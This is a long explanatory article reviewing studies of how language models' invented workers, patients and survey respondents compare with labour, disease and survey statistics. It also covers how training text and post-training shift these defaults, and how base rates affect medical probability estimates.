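Some of the shortage of White workers comes from how people are counted. American statistics also count Hispanic people under a race, often White, whereas the models gave fewer than 1% of their workers more than one label. A cook who is both White and Hispanic in the official figures would usually be only Hispanic in a model's profile. The four average gaps add up to −11 points instead of zero, so this difference in counting may account for roughly a third of the missing White workers.

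The audit didn't count anything in the models' training text, so it can't show where these errors come from. A simple form of reporting bias would produce the opposite error for Black workers. In the online news that Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez counted, writers were far more likely to mention that a woman was Black than that a woman was white, so a model that followed those mentions would invent too many Black workers.

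### One kind of worker per job

The models varied much less than the workforce does. In the typical occupation, every worker that DeepSeek and Mistral invented had the same gender.

| | Share of the more common gender in the typical occupation | Shift in women's share in the median occupation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99% | +10.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | +9.1 points |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | +6.9 points |
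| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | −7.6 points |

The researchers also measured variety with *entropy*, which for two genders is 0 when everyone has the same gender and 1 when the split is even. The real occupations averaged 0.66, the value for a split of about 83 to 17. Mistral averaged 0.15, the value for a split of about 98 to 2.

This concentration is defensible if the user wanted a typical worker, but it can only enlarge an existing majority. It doesn't explain why, in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the invented workers had the gender that is the minority in real life. In 20 of those, the models replaced a male majority with a female one. Only 23% of American chefs are women, so a model that always described a typical chef would describe a man. Instead, women made up 59% to 100% of the chefs, depending on the model.

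Gemini was the most varied of the four models. Its average entropy for race nearly matched the workforce's, though 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic. It also reversed the real majority most often. For example, 78% of its engineers were women, compared with 15% in the workforce. The researchers suspect that Google had tuned Gemini for diversity, but the Google post they cite is about Gemini's image generator.

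Gemini can have a negative shift and still invent many female engineers, because the regression gives less weight to unusual occupations and so can miss reversals like this one. The audit also reports a pooled shift for women of −6.1 points across the four models. That is hard to reconcile with the positive shifts for three of them, or with the audit's statement that women were modestly overrepresented on average, so the results for each model are a better guide.

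The profiles also left out a real difference in pay. Across the occupations with enough data, the median gap between American men and women in the same job is $7,592 a year in men's favor. In the profiles from three of the four models, the median gap was zero.

### More women, but the same ranking of jobs

Models also produced too many women when asked to write fiction. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models for the opening of a story about a character in one of 106 occupations. They ran each prompt 75 times per model and inferred the character's gender from the name. Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of a model's characters. Women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men were in 5. The average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in the labor statistics.

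The models still ranked the jobs so that those people consider most masculine had the fewest women. Chen and colleagues compared each model's ranking with the labor statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of jobs in the same order and −1 when they disagree on every pair. For Google's Gemma 2 27B, tau was 0.62 with the labor statistics and 0.72 with the ratings. Ignoring ties, its order matched the statistics on about 81% of pairs and the ratings on about 86%. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the statistics.

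This suggests that models learn stereotypes better than they learn the workforce, but the comparison favors the ratings. The labor statistics are coarser. For example, they combine writers and authors, which the ratings treat as separate jobs. The ratings also come from a 2003 study, while the labor statistics are from 2023. Models learn from text written over many years, so their rankings could partly reflect an older workforce.

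Other AI systems have different defaults. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion underrepresented women by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points across 20 occupations. Women are 48% of American scientists but made up 1 to 18% of the scientists in the pictures. Language models also differ from one another when the request doesn't mention a job. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that when models invented people from personality-test answers alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 leaned towards women, while two Llama models leaned towards men.

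Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the surplus of women. They ran the same test on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from before such training was common, and 82% of its protagonists were men. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller than current models and learned from different text, so the comparison is weak evidence. A better test is to follow one model through its training.

### How well does text reflect who does which job?

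Early research gave some reason to trust text on this subject. It used *word embeddings*, lists of numbers calculated for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so researchers can check whether "programmer" is closer to "man" or to "woman". *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) showed that embeddings made from web text reproduce many biases that psychologists have measured in people. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), explains that some of these associations are accurate. The same method recovered the real proportions of women in particular jobs, and of men and women with particular first names.

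Later studies found a weaker match. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared 62 occupations with British employment figures and found a correlation of 0.57. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) found a strong relationship with real shares. But when its analysis included both those shares and people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job is, only the ratings still predicted the embeddings.

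Even a perfect correlation would not show that text gives the right share of women in each job. If women's share in the text were exactly half their real share in every job, the correlation would still be 1. In the terms of the audit's regression, a correlation can show that text puts jobs in the right order but can't detect a shift. To find a shift, researchers have to compare the shares themselves.

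### An older base model follows its text

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made that comparison for OLMo 7B, a model trained on a public corpus called Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted how often male and female words, such as "he" and "daughter", appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. In most occupations, women's share of these words was lower than their share of the real workers, so a man in a given job tends to be written about more than a woman in the same job.

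These counts are rough. For example, a sentence about a nurse who helped her father contains a male word, although the nurse is a woman. But such errors would mostly move the shares towards the overall balance of male and female words in the corpus, and wouldn't by themselves explain why some jobs lean so much further towards men than others.

The researchers then had the base model finish sentences such as "On a typical day, the engineer", using 23 openings. They kept the completions that contained words for only one gender. Women's share of these completions correlated strongly with their share in Dolma, but was on average 8.5 percentage points lower. The result barely changed with the opening or the sampling settings.

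This is good evidence that the model's defaults came from its text. A model that had learned nothing about these jobs and guessed evenly would have made half the workers women, but this one didn't. The extra 8.5 points look like concentration, where a model gives the more common answer even more often than its text does. Most jobs in Dolma lean towards men, so concentration would make them lean further. But in cleaning jobs, where Dolma has almost as many female words as male ones, the base model gave women a slightly higher share than the text did.

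The study didn't single out jobs with similar real shares of women but different shares in the text. Comparing those jobs would be an even better test, for the same reason that comparing causes B and C was useful in the invented country.

### Post-training pushes the other way

Thaler and colleagues ran a similar test on two later versions of the same model. Developers made the first by training the base model on example responses, and the second by also training it on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. The table shows how many percentage points women's share of the output was above or below their share in Dolma.

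| | Base model | After example responses | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

Because Dolma has too few women, the first increase brought the model closer to the real workforce. After the second, it invented too many women in most occupations. The share of women changed least in manual jobs, so much of the stereotyped ranking remained.

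Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave the base model sentences to complete and gave the later versions requests such as "Describe a specific person who is an engineer". This difference in prompts could account for part of the change from the first column to the second, but not for the change from the second to the third, where the prompts were the same.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tests a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, at three stages of post-training. The model wrote short narratives about someone in one of 15 occupations who either had or hadn't attended university. A second model judged whether each narrative was about a man or a woman. When the prompt had stated the gender, the second model was right 90.5% of the time.

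The odds of a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example responses, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after training on tasks with automatically checked answers. The odds are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man, so the same ratio changes the share of women by different amounts:

| Share of women in the base model | After example responses | After preference training | After checked tasks |
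|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

The shares in the first column are made up, and the others are calculated from the odds ratios. The first stage of training clearly had an effect. The evidence that later stages added to it is weaker, because the uncertainty ranges for the three ratios overlap a great deal. Occupation still mattered far more than training. The odds that a worker was a woman were over 1,000 times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter.

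### The instruction data do not explain the shift

Copying the text used in post-training would not fully explain why these versions stopped inventing mostly men. In the example responses for OLMo 7B, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male. These responses were more balanced than Dolma, so copying them could explain why the model moved towards an even split, but not why it ended up with too many women.

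OLMo 3's instruction data presents the same puzzle. Female words such as "she" and "mother" are 7.7% more common in it than male ones, but most of the 15 occupations appear mainly in connection with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither fact accounts for the shift. But their evidence is incomplete, because they judged workers' gender only from the users' messages, and this kind of training usually teaches a model to produce the responses. If the responses describe more women than the requests do, the data could explain more of the shift than it seems to.

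Preference training makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, so the difference between the two sets matters more than what either contains. This can also push a model in a direction that neither set leans. In the preference data for OLMo 7B, both sets leaned towards men, but the average imbalance was larger in the rejected responses (20.4%) than in the preferred ones (12.8%). A model could learn from this difference that mentioning women makes a response better. Thaler and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it, for example by training on preference data without the difference.

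Concentration may then enlarge a small shift. Suppose the first stages of post-training raise women's share of invented chemists from 45% to 55%. If later training rewards the model for giving its most common answer, the share could rise to nearly 100%, whereas it would have fallen towards zero from 45%. This would explain why assistants sometimes completely reverse the real majority, as the audit found for chefs, but no study has yet tested this explanation.

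Developers may also have deliberately encouraged models to invent more female workers. The audit and Chen and colleagues both raise this possibility, but a finished model's behavior can't show whether the increase was deliberate or a side effect.

### Why does a newer base model already lean towards women?

Post-training doesn't fully explain OLMo 3's results, because its base model already gave women more than their real share in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered for their study. OLMo 7B's base model did the opposite. The published results don't show which of several possible reasons is right.

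The newer base model learned from a lot of text that other models wrote. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, describes a stage called *midtraining*, in which they trained the base model on about 100 billion more tokens of selected material after the initial pretraining. More than half of this material was synthetic. The synthetic part included examples of instructions with responses, as well as multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini had written from Reddit discussions. In the stories GPT-4o mini wrote in Chen and colleagues' study, the share of men was 22 points below the labor statistics. If assistants overrepresent women, a base model trained on their writing could learn to do the same.

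But much of the synthetic text is mathematics and computer code, which may contain little about who does which job. The developers also took their web pages from a new collection, which could differ from Dolma in how often it mentions women at work. Gadhia and colleagues counted words only in the instruction data, so nobody has yet repeated Thaler and colleagues' analysis of Dolma on OLMo 3's pretraining corpus.

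The prompts may also matter. OLMo 7B completed short phrases that didn't mention gender. The prompt for OLMo 3's base model included a promise to fill in missing details, such as name, gender and ethnicity. Mentioning gender could lead a model to choose a less expected one. Gadhia and colleagues gave the model a similar cue at every stage, so the cue is more likely to explain the base model's starting point than the changes between stages.

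Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same prompts to both base models, and to OLMo 3 just before and just after midtraining. Whatever the cause, a base model trained on instruction examples and assistants' writing no longer reflects only what models learn from human text. Comparing it with the finished assistant could therefore understate the effect of later training.

### What do models answer when asked directly?

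A model that invents mostly female engineers doesn't necessarily believe that most engineers are women. The studies above covered only the workers that models described, not the same models' estimates of the real shares.

In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who most often does each of 22 jobs and household tasks in their country. Only 30 respondents were American, but their answers about 12 occupations had a correlation of 0.95 with the labor statistics. The researchers then put the same questions to eight models, including GPT-5.1, and separately asked the models to write material such as film and podcast scripts about someone doing each job or task.

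The direct answers followed people's answers fairly well. For the five general-purpose models, the correlation averaged 0.81 across the four countries. The scripts contained more men than the direct answers implied, by an average of 0.72 on a scale from −2 for always men to +2 for always women. The difference was large in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. When the prompts for the three countries outside the United States were in English, it was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

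This is the opposite of the surplus of women in the English profiles and stories, so no single default applies to every request. Film and television have about three male characters for every female one, and a model asked for a script may be following what it has learned about scripts. Post-training may also change defaults less in languages that are rarer in its examples.

The direct answers suggest that inaccurate beliefs about the workforce aren't the main cause of these mismatches, at least for the models Kazemi and colleagues tested. The researchers also added instructions meant to balance the scripts. These reduced the surplus of men, but some produced too many women instead, and the scripts then matched people's answers less well.

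## Do models picture patients as disease statistics do?

If a model is wrong about who gets a disease, that can affect a diagnosis. Researchers have found that the links models make between diseases and groups of people match the text somewhat better than they match real disease rates, but often match neither. For many diseases, assistants asked to invent patients also make far too many of them Black.

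### Counting patients in The Pile

The 2024 benchmark *Cross-Care*, by Chen and colleagues, used The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of mostly English text, and two families of models trained on it, Pythia and Mamba. The researchers listed terms for 89 diseases, six racial or ethnic groups and three genders, and counted how often a disease and a group appeared together in stretches of 50 to 250 tokens.

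To measure the models' associations, the researchers put each pair of disease and group into ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] patients are usually [group]". They averaged each model's scores for the ten sentences and ranked the groups for each disease. Consistent American prevalence figures were available for only 15 of the diseases. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau.

The rank correlation (tau) between the models' rankings and the real rates was close to zero for Pythia and Mamba models of every size. The rankings usually agreed better with the text, especially for gender. For race, though, a model's top-ranked group often wasn't the one The Pile mentioned most. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, whereas The Pile mentioned Indigenous people second least often for 86 of the 89 diseases.

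On gender, larger models followed the text less closely than smaller ones but were no closer to the real rates. Models also didn't follow the text more closely for the diseases it mentions most.

### Disease rates and numbers of patients

Part of the mismatch arises because the real figures are rates within each group, such as the share of Indigenous Americans who have diabetes, while the number of mentions also depends on the group's size. Even a text that mentioned every patient once would mention white patients most for all 15 diseases, because most Americans are white.

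The table below shows how much this matters for diabetes. The third column gives each group's estimated share of patients, calculated by multiplying its diabetes rate by its share of the American population.

| | Diabetes rate | Share of patients (estimate) | Share of mentions in The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.6% | 50% | 48% |
| Black | 13.1% | 16% | 27% |
| Hispanic | 13.2% | 25% | 9% |
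| Asian | 11.4% | 7% | 11% |
| Indigenous | 23.5% | 2% | 5% |

The ranking by mentions looks almost backwards when compared with the rates (tau of −0.8), but it has a tau of 0.6 with the estimated shares of patients. The remaining distortion is much smaller than the comparison with rates suggests. A Black patient gets about 1.8 times as many mentions as a white patient, and a Hispanic patient gets about 0.4 times as many as a white patient.

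The templates also mix the two quantities. "Diabetes patients are usually white" is about shares of patients, while "diabetes is more common in Indigenous patients" is about rates. A model could judge both correctly and still get a poor score when the researchers average them.

The data have other problems. "White" and "black" are also colors, so a passage about diabetes and white blood cells counts as a mention of white people. The researchers tried software that separates these meanings, but it was too slow for so much text. Their prevalence table lists a rate of zero for kidney disease among Indigenous Americans. Their ranking also puts women above men for diabetes, although the listed rate is higher for men. With only men and women to rank, each disease scores either 1 or −1, so one reversed ranking changes the average over 15 diseases by 0.13.

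### Rankings that depend on the language

Chen and colleagues also tested models trained on other text, with the templates translated into three more languages. None had a tau above 0.35 with the real rates, and the median was slightly below zero. The table shows how often Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, ranked each group first across the 89 diseases.

| | Race or ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
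| English | Black 70, white 19 | Female 53, male 36 |
| Chinese | White 89 | Male 88, female 1 |
| Spanish | Black 89 | Non-binary 45, male 44 |
| French | White 89 | Female 89 |

These rankings are hard to read as beliefs about disease. A model that ranks the same group first for all 89 diseases is probably responding to the word for the group, or to how well that word fits the sentence. In English, the newer Llama 3 70B ranked Asian people first for every disease, although they had the lowest rate of the five groups for 11 of the 15 diseases with real figures.

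Later training changed the rankings without correcting them. In English, four versions of Llama 2 70B, each given different further training, ranked women first for 67 to 79 diseases, up from 53 before that training. One of the four was trained on extra medical text, but its rankings were not consistently closer to the real rates. The number of diseases for which Black people ranked first rose to 86 in Meta's own chat version but fell to between 54 and 65 in the other three.

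### Black patients in online text

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Seeds of Stereotypes*, counted mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens built to resemble the training text of Meta's first Llama model. Of the disease mentions, 8% had a term for race within the surrounding 100 words, while 43% had one for gender. Of the race terms, 46% referred to Black people, who make up 12% of the American population. White people accounted for 38% of the terms and 58% of the population, and Hispanic people for 8% and 19%.

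Population share is a poor standard for diseases that are more common in one group. But the text also overrepresented Black people relative to actual patients for every disease except hepatitis B. Some of this excess may again come from uses of "black" as a color. Writers also tend not to mention a patient's race when the patient is white, just as the news reports in an earlier section seldom described a woman as white.

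The same study compared the text with patients invented by GPT-4 and found mixed evidence that the text explains the invented patients. For hypertension, the text slightly overrepresented Black patients, and GPT-4 overrepresented them far more. Concentration could explain the gap if Black patients were already the most common answer. For tuberculosis, however, the text underrepresented Hispanic patients, while GPT-4 invented too many. The researchers suggest that a model may connect a group with a disease indirectly, for example through poverty, which counting how often the two terms appear together would miss.

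### The patients that models invent

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for short case descriptions, like those medical students learn from, of patients with 18 conditions. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times per condition. In 12 of the 18 conditions, the share of at least one racial group among the generated patients differed from published American figures by more than 20 percentage points.

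In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two models that reason before answering, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They specified American patients in their prompts and generated 36,000 cases. The first five rows show the median error across conditions, in percentage points.

| | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
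|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 | +31 |
| White | −8 | −21 |
| Hispanic | −14 | −9 |
| Asian | −5 | −4 |
| Women | −27 | −23 |
| Conditions with an error above 20 points for some race | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with an error above 20 points for gender | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

GPT-4's median error for Black patients had been +15 points, so reasoning did not bring the patients closer to the statistics. The comparison is inexact because Docking and colleagues took GPT-4's results from the earlier study instead of running it again. The errors also varied widely between conditions, and o3-mini's ranged from −12 to +75 points for Black patients.

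Results for heart disease suggest that newer models can get closer to the real gender balance. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports that when GPT-4 invented patients, it made too many of them men for 14 of 15 heart and circulation conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. Men made up 90% of its heart failure patients, compared with about half in reality. GPT-4o invented too many men for 11 of the conditions, by 19 points, and too many women for the other four, by 17. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones could differ.

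Models can also make opposite errors about the same disease. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared patients invented by three Chinese models with Chinese national surveys. About 80% of real hypertension patients had little education, compared with 91% of those invented by Baidu's Ernie and 18% of those invented by Alibaba's Qwen. Ethnic minorities were 10% of the real patients, 20% of Qwen's and none of those from the third model, Baichuan. The study didn't examine the training text, but a distortion common to all Chinese writing couldn't produce errors in both directions.

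### What is a typical patient?

Docking and colleagues offer an explanation other than prejudice. A model may be writing a typical case, while the study treats its answers as a random sample of patients. This fits the gender results, since both models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever gender was more common among real patients.

It fits the results for race only if "typical" refers to the group with the highest *rate* of a disease, rather than the group with the most patients. By the same estimate as for diabetes, about 59% of Americans with hypertension are white and 16% are Black, so a model that always described the most common kind of patient would describe a white one. Instead, both models invented too many Black patients with hypertension, and Black Americans have the highest rate in the same figures.

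The models may be describing who is most at risk when the user wants to know who the patients are. Docking and colleagues read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before 20 of its cases and found that it justified its choice of patients with phrases such as "more prevalent in", without citing any figures. A disease can be more prevalent in a small group even though most patients belong to a large one. Twenty cases are too few to be conclusive, and written reasoning may not reveal everything that affects an answer. But this explanation would also explain the contrast with occupations, where assistants invented almost no Black workers for most jobs.

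A teacher may have good reasons to show students a patient from a high-risk group, but a whole set of such cases would teach them that the disease hardly affects anyone else. These associations may also affect diagnosis. When Zack and colleagues changed only the patient's race or gender in a case, GPT-4 was more likely to list possible diagnoses stereotypically associated with the patient's group.

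### How a base rate changes a test result

A model that gives medical advice needs base rates even when nobody asks for one. Suppose a test catches 90% of the people who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. A patient tests positive and asks a model what the result means. The true base rate is 1%, but the model behaves as if it were 10%. For 1,000 people like the patient:

| | True base rate of 1% | Believed base rate of 10% |
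|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 10 | 100 |
| People with the disease who test positive | 9 | 90 |
| Healthy people who test positive | 99 | 90 |
| Chance of disease after a positive result | 9 / 108 = 8.3% | 90 / 180 = 50% |

The model's answer would put the patient's chance of having the disease at 1 in 2, when it is about 1 in 12. This could happen even if the model's arithmetic and information about the test were perfect. The patient might then agree to a risky procedure that the real probability wouldn't justify.

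Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after a positive result = odds before × (chance of a positive if ill ÷ chance of a positive if healthy).

For this test the last factor is 90% / 10%, or 9. Before the test, the model's odds (1 to 9) are 11 times the true odds (1 to 99), and they stay 11 times too high however many tests follow. After a second positive result from an independent test of the same quality, the true probability is 45% and the model's estimate is 90%.

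These numbers are close to those for breast cancer screening. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that catches 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of women have cancer, only about 7% of those with one positive test have it.

### Do models know these probabilities?

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 five cases that 553 doctors and other practitioners had answered in a survey. GPT-4 answered each case 100 times. The table compares median answers with ranges from the scientific literature.

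| | Before the test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After a positive result: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Bacteria in the urine without symptoms | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
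| Statistical puzzle | | | | 2% | 2% | 95% |

GPT-4's estimates were usually closer to the reference than the clinicians' estimates, but they were too high for three of the four diseases before any test. In the urine case, the estimate was probably too high because GPT-4 relied on the question's description of the patient as having an infection.

GPT-4 made a different error in the heart case, where it badly overrated a positive stress test. Its starting estimate of 3% was within the reference range, but it raised the estimate to 69% after the test. That multiplies the odds by about 72, whereas the reference figures imply a factor of 2 or 3, so a better base rate wouldn't have fixed the answer.

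GPT-4 solved the puzzle correctly, but most clinicians did not. An earlier version of ChatGPT had more trouble with such calculations. Weisenthal (2023), in *ChatGPT and post-test probability*, found that it made more mistakes with Bayes' rule when the problem used medical terms instead of abstract letters. GPT-4's results suggest that its main difficulty was knowing which numbers to put into the rule, so it would help if the patient or doctor supplied the base rate and the test's accuracy. The base rate has to be for people like the patient, because someone with symptoms is more likely to be ill than someone attending a routine screening.

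Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same five cases to OpenAI's o1-preview. Its estimates were similar to GPT-4's, except that they were closer to the reference for the heart test. Elsewhere in the study, o1-preview was much better than GPT-4 at diagnosing difficult published cases. A model can therefore become better at naming diseases without becoming much better at estimating how likely they are.

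Smaller models did far worse with real patients. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two open models the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients, of whom 43% had sepsis, 16% had an irregular heartbeat and 11% had heart failure. The models' probabilities ranked a patient with a disease above one without it only about half the time, as guessing would.

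Calibration was also worse for the less common conditions. The estimates based on token probabilities would show this pattern even without a tendency to overrate rare diseases, because they were always between 32% and 34%. An estimate of about a third for every patient is 10 points too low for sepsis and 22 points too high for heart failure. A model with no information about how common these conditions are could produce the same estimates.

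### How far does counting words get?

Mentions in text do contain useful medical information. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, built a program that diagnoses patients from word counts alone. For a disease d and clues x₁ to x_k, such as double vision and a drooping eyelid, it calculates

score(d) = P(d) × P(x₁ | d) × … × P(x_k | d).

It estimates P(d), the disease's base rate, from how often the text mentions the disease rather than how often people have it. It estimates P(x | d), the probability of each clue given the disease, from how often the clue appears near mentions of the disease. The test used 719 questions from American medical licensing exams, each with five possible diagnoses.

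| Text used | Word counts | Model trained on similar text |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 46.7% | 44.1% (OLMo 7B) |
| RedPajama | 44.5% | 47.0% (LLaMA 65B) |

The similar scores don't mean that the models were counting words. The program and OLMo were both right on 24.8% of the questions, compared with about 20.6% expected by chance given their scores. Exam questions are also a poor test of base rates, because their writers don't choose diseases in proportion to how common they are. A program that greatly overestimated how common a rare disease is could still do well if the exam asked about that disease often.

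### Do models suggest rare diseases too often?

Language models may suggest rare diseases too seldom, though researchers do not seem to have tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from *MoBayes* (2026), which compares a language model working alone with a system that leaves the diagnostic reasoning to a separate Bayesian program. On a benchmark of 49 diseases, the language model was much less accurate for the rarest third, although it also declined to give a diagnosis more often in those cases. *MoBayes* attributes this to medical text mentioning common diseases more. Case reports might have the opposite effect, because doctors publish unusual cases and have little reason to write up another common cold.

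Missing rare diseases doesn't by itself show that a model has the base rates wrong. When symptoms fit both a common disease and a rare one, a doctor who knew the base rates perfectly would choose the common one and miss most of the rare cases. A system that treated all diseases as equally likely would catch more rare cases, but in a clinic it would also alarm many patients with common diseases.

Mentioning a rare disease is not always a mistake, because doctors are trained to consider dangerous conditions even when they are unlikely. A fair test would give models a realistic mix of patients and ask for the probability of each disease they suggest. If the diseases a model rated at 10% were present in only 1% of cases, it would be overrating them.

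## Do models exaggerate group differences, and when should answers match the statistics?

When assistants invent patients with hypertension, they make too many of them Black, which exaggerates a real difference in rates. People also exaggerate real differences between groups, and models do the same when they describe political parties or predict how voters would answer a survey. But models understate other differences, and some answers about people shouldn't be based on statistics, even accurate ones.

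### The kernel-of-truth account

According to the *kernel-of-truth* account, a stereotype starts from a real difference between groups and exaggerates it. In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) give the example of red hair among the Irish. Only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, but that is a much larger share than elsewhere. Red hair therefore comes to mind when people think of the Irish, and they overestimate how common it is.

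The theory measures how *representative* a trait t is of a group G by comparing G with another group, −G:

R(t) = P(t | G) / P(t | −G).

People then give too much weight to traits with a high ratio. In one version of the theory, the weight is the ratio itself:

believed share of t = P(t | G) R(t) / Σ P(s | G) R(s),

where the sum runs over all the alternatives s, including t. Suppose 10% of one group and 2% of another have red hair. The ratio is 5 for red hair and about 0.92 for all other colors together (90% divided by 98%). The believed share of redheads in the first group is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.83), or about 38%.

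This is the reporting-rate formula from the first section with representativeness in place of the reporting rate. If writers mention traits more often when those traits set a group further apart, their text already contains the stereotype, and a model could learn it from the number of mentions. Alternatively, a model could learn the true shares and exaggerate them when it answers. The studies of models in this section didn't count mentions in training text, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

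Stereotypes can be especially inaccurate when two groups are very similar. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are elderly, and the state's largest age group is 19 to 44, yet people think of Floridians as elderly. Bordalo and colleagues describe such errors as a form of base rate neglect. The stereotype that Swedes are blond is more accurate, because blond hair both distinguishes Swedes and is common among them.

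Many of the studies that Bordalo and colleagues review found that people have roughly accurate beliefs about race and gender, while the evidence that people exaggerate differences is stronger for age and politics.

### Exaggerated averages

For positions on a scale, a simple formula describes the exaggeration:

predicted mean of a group = (1 + g) × its real mean − g × the other group's real mean.

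Suppose two groups have real means of 6 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and g is 0.5. The predicted means are 1.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 7 and 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the gap doubles from 2 points to 4. In general, the gap grows by a factor of 1 + 2g. If g is zero, the predictions are accurate, and if it is slightly negative, they understate the difference. The formula can't hold for very large differences, since real means of 9 and 3 would give a predicted mean of 12, which is above the top of the scale.

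Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, applied this formula to Republicans and Democrats. They took ten questions from a long-running American election survey, such as whether the government or private insurance should pay medical bills. They calculated the real means from the positions each party's supporters gave for themselves, and compared them with where people and six language models placed the two parties.

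The average g was 0.44 for people and ranged from 0.59 to 1.66 for the models, with GPT-4 at 0.89. If the same g applied to both parties, the gap between them would be about 1.9 times its real size in people's estimates and 2.8 times in GPT-4's.

These averages are imprecise. For people and for three of the six models, the standard deviation of g was larger than the average. On a separate questionnaire about moral values, Llama 3 8B understated the differences, with an average g of −0.33.

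The study also asked the models to place the party, while the real means describe its supporters. Parties may be further apart than their supporters, so some of the apparent exaggeration may be correct. That wouldn't explain why the models exaggerated more than people who answered the same question. However, these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

### Simulated survey respondents

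More recent models also exaggerate political differences. For *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party of real respondents to an American survey, and asked how each person would answer. They ran a similar test with a survey of values in 63 countries. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers a characteristic explains:

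share explained = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups).

One question was whether it is better if the man achieves outside the home and the woman takes care of the family. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's answers and 60 to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers and up to 67% in the models' answers. Greater capability didn't reduce the exaggeration, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

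A high share can mean that a model puts the groups too far apart, but it can also mean that the model makes the members of each group too much alike. These invented figures are for two groups of equal size:

| | Group means | Standard deviation within each group | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 6 and 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Model doubles the gap | 7 and 3 | 3 | 31% |
| Model cuts the spread to a quarter | 6 and 4 | 0.75 | 64% |
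| Model doubles the gap and halves the spread | 7 and 3 | 1.5 | 64% |

In the third row, the model has both averages exactly right, and concentration alone raises the share from 10% to 64%. The benchmark's percentages therefore don't prove that the models had false beliefs about the average conservative or liberal.

A second test, in which the models stated a probability for every possible answer, gives better evidence. These probabilities reproduced the overall spread of American answers almost perfectly, but group membership still explained too much of that spread. Since the total spread was about right, the groups' averages must have been too far apart.

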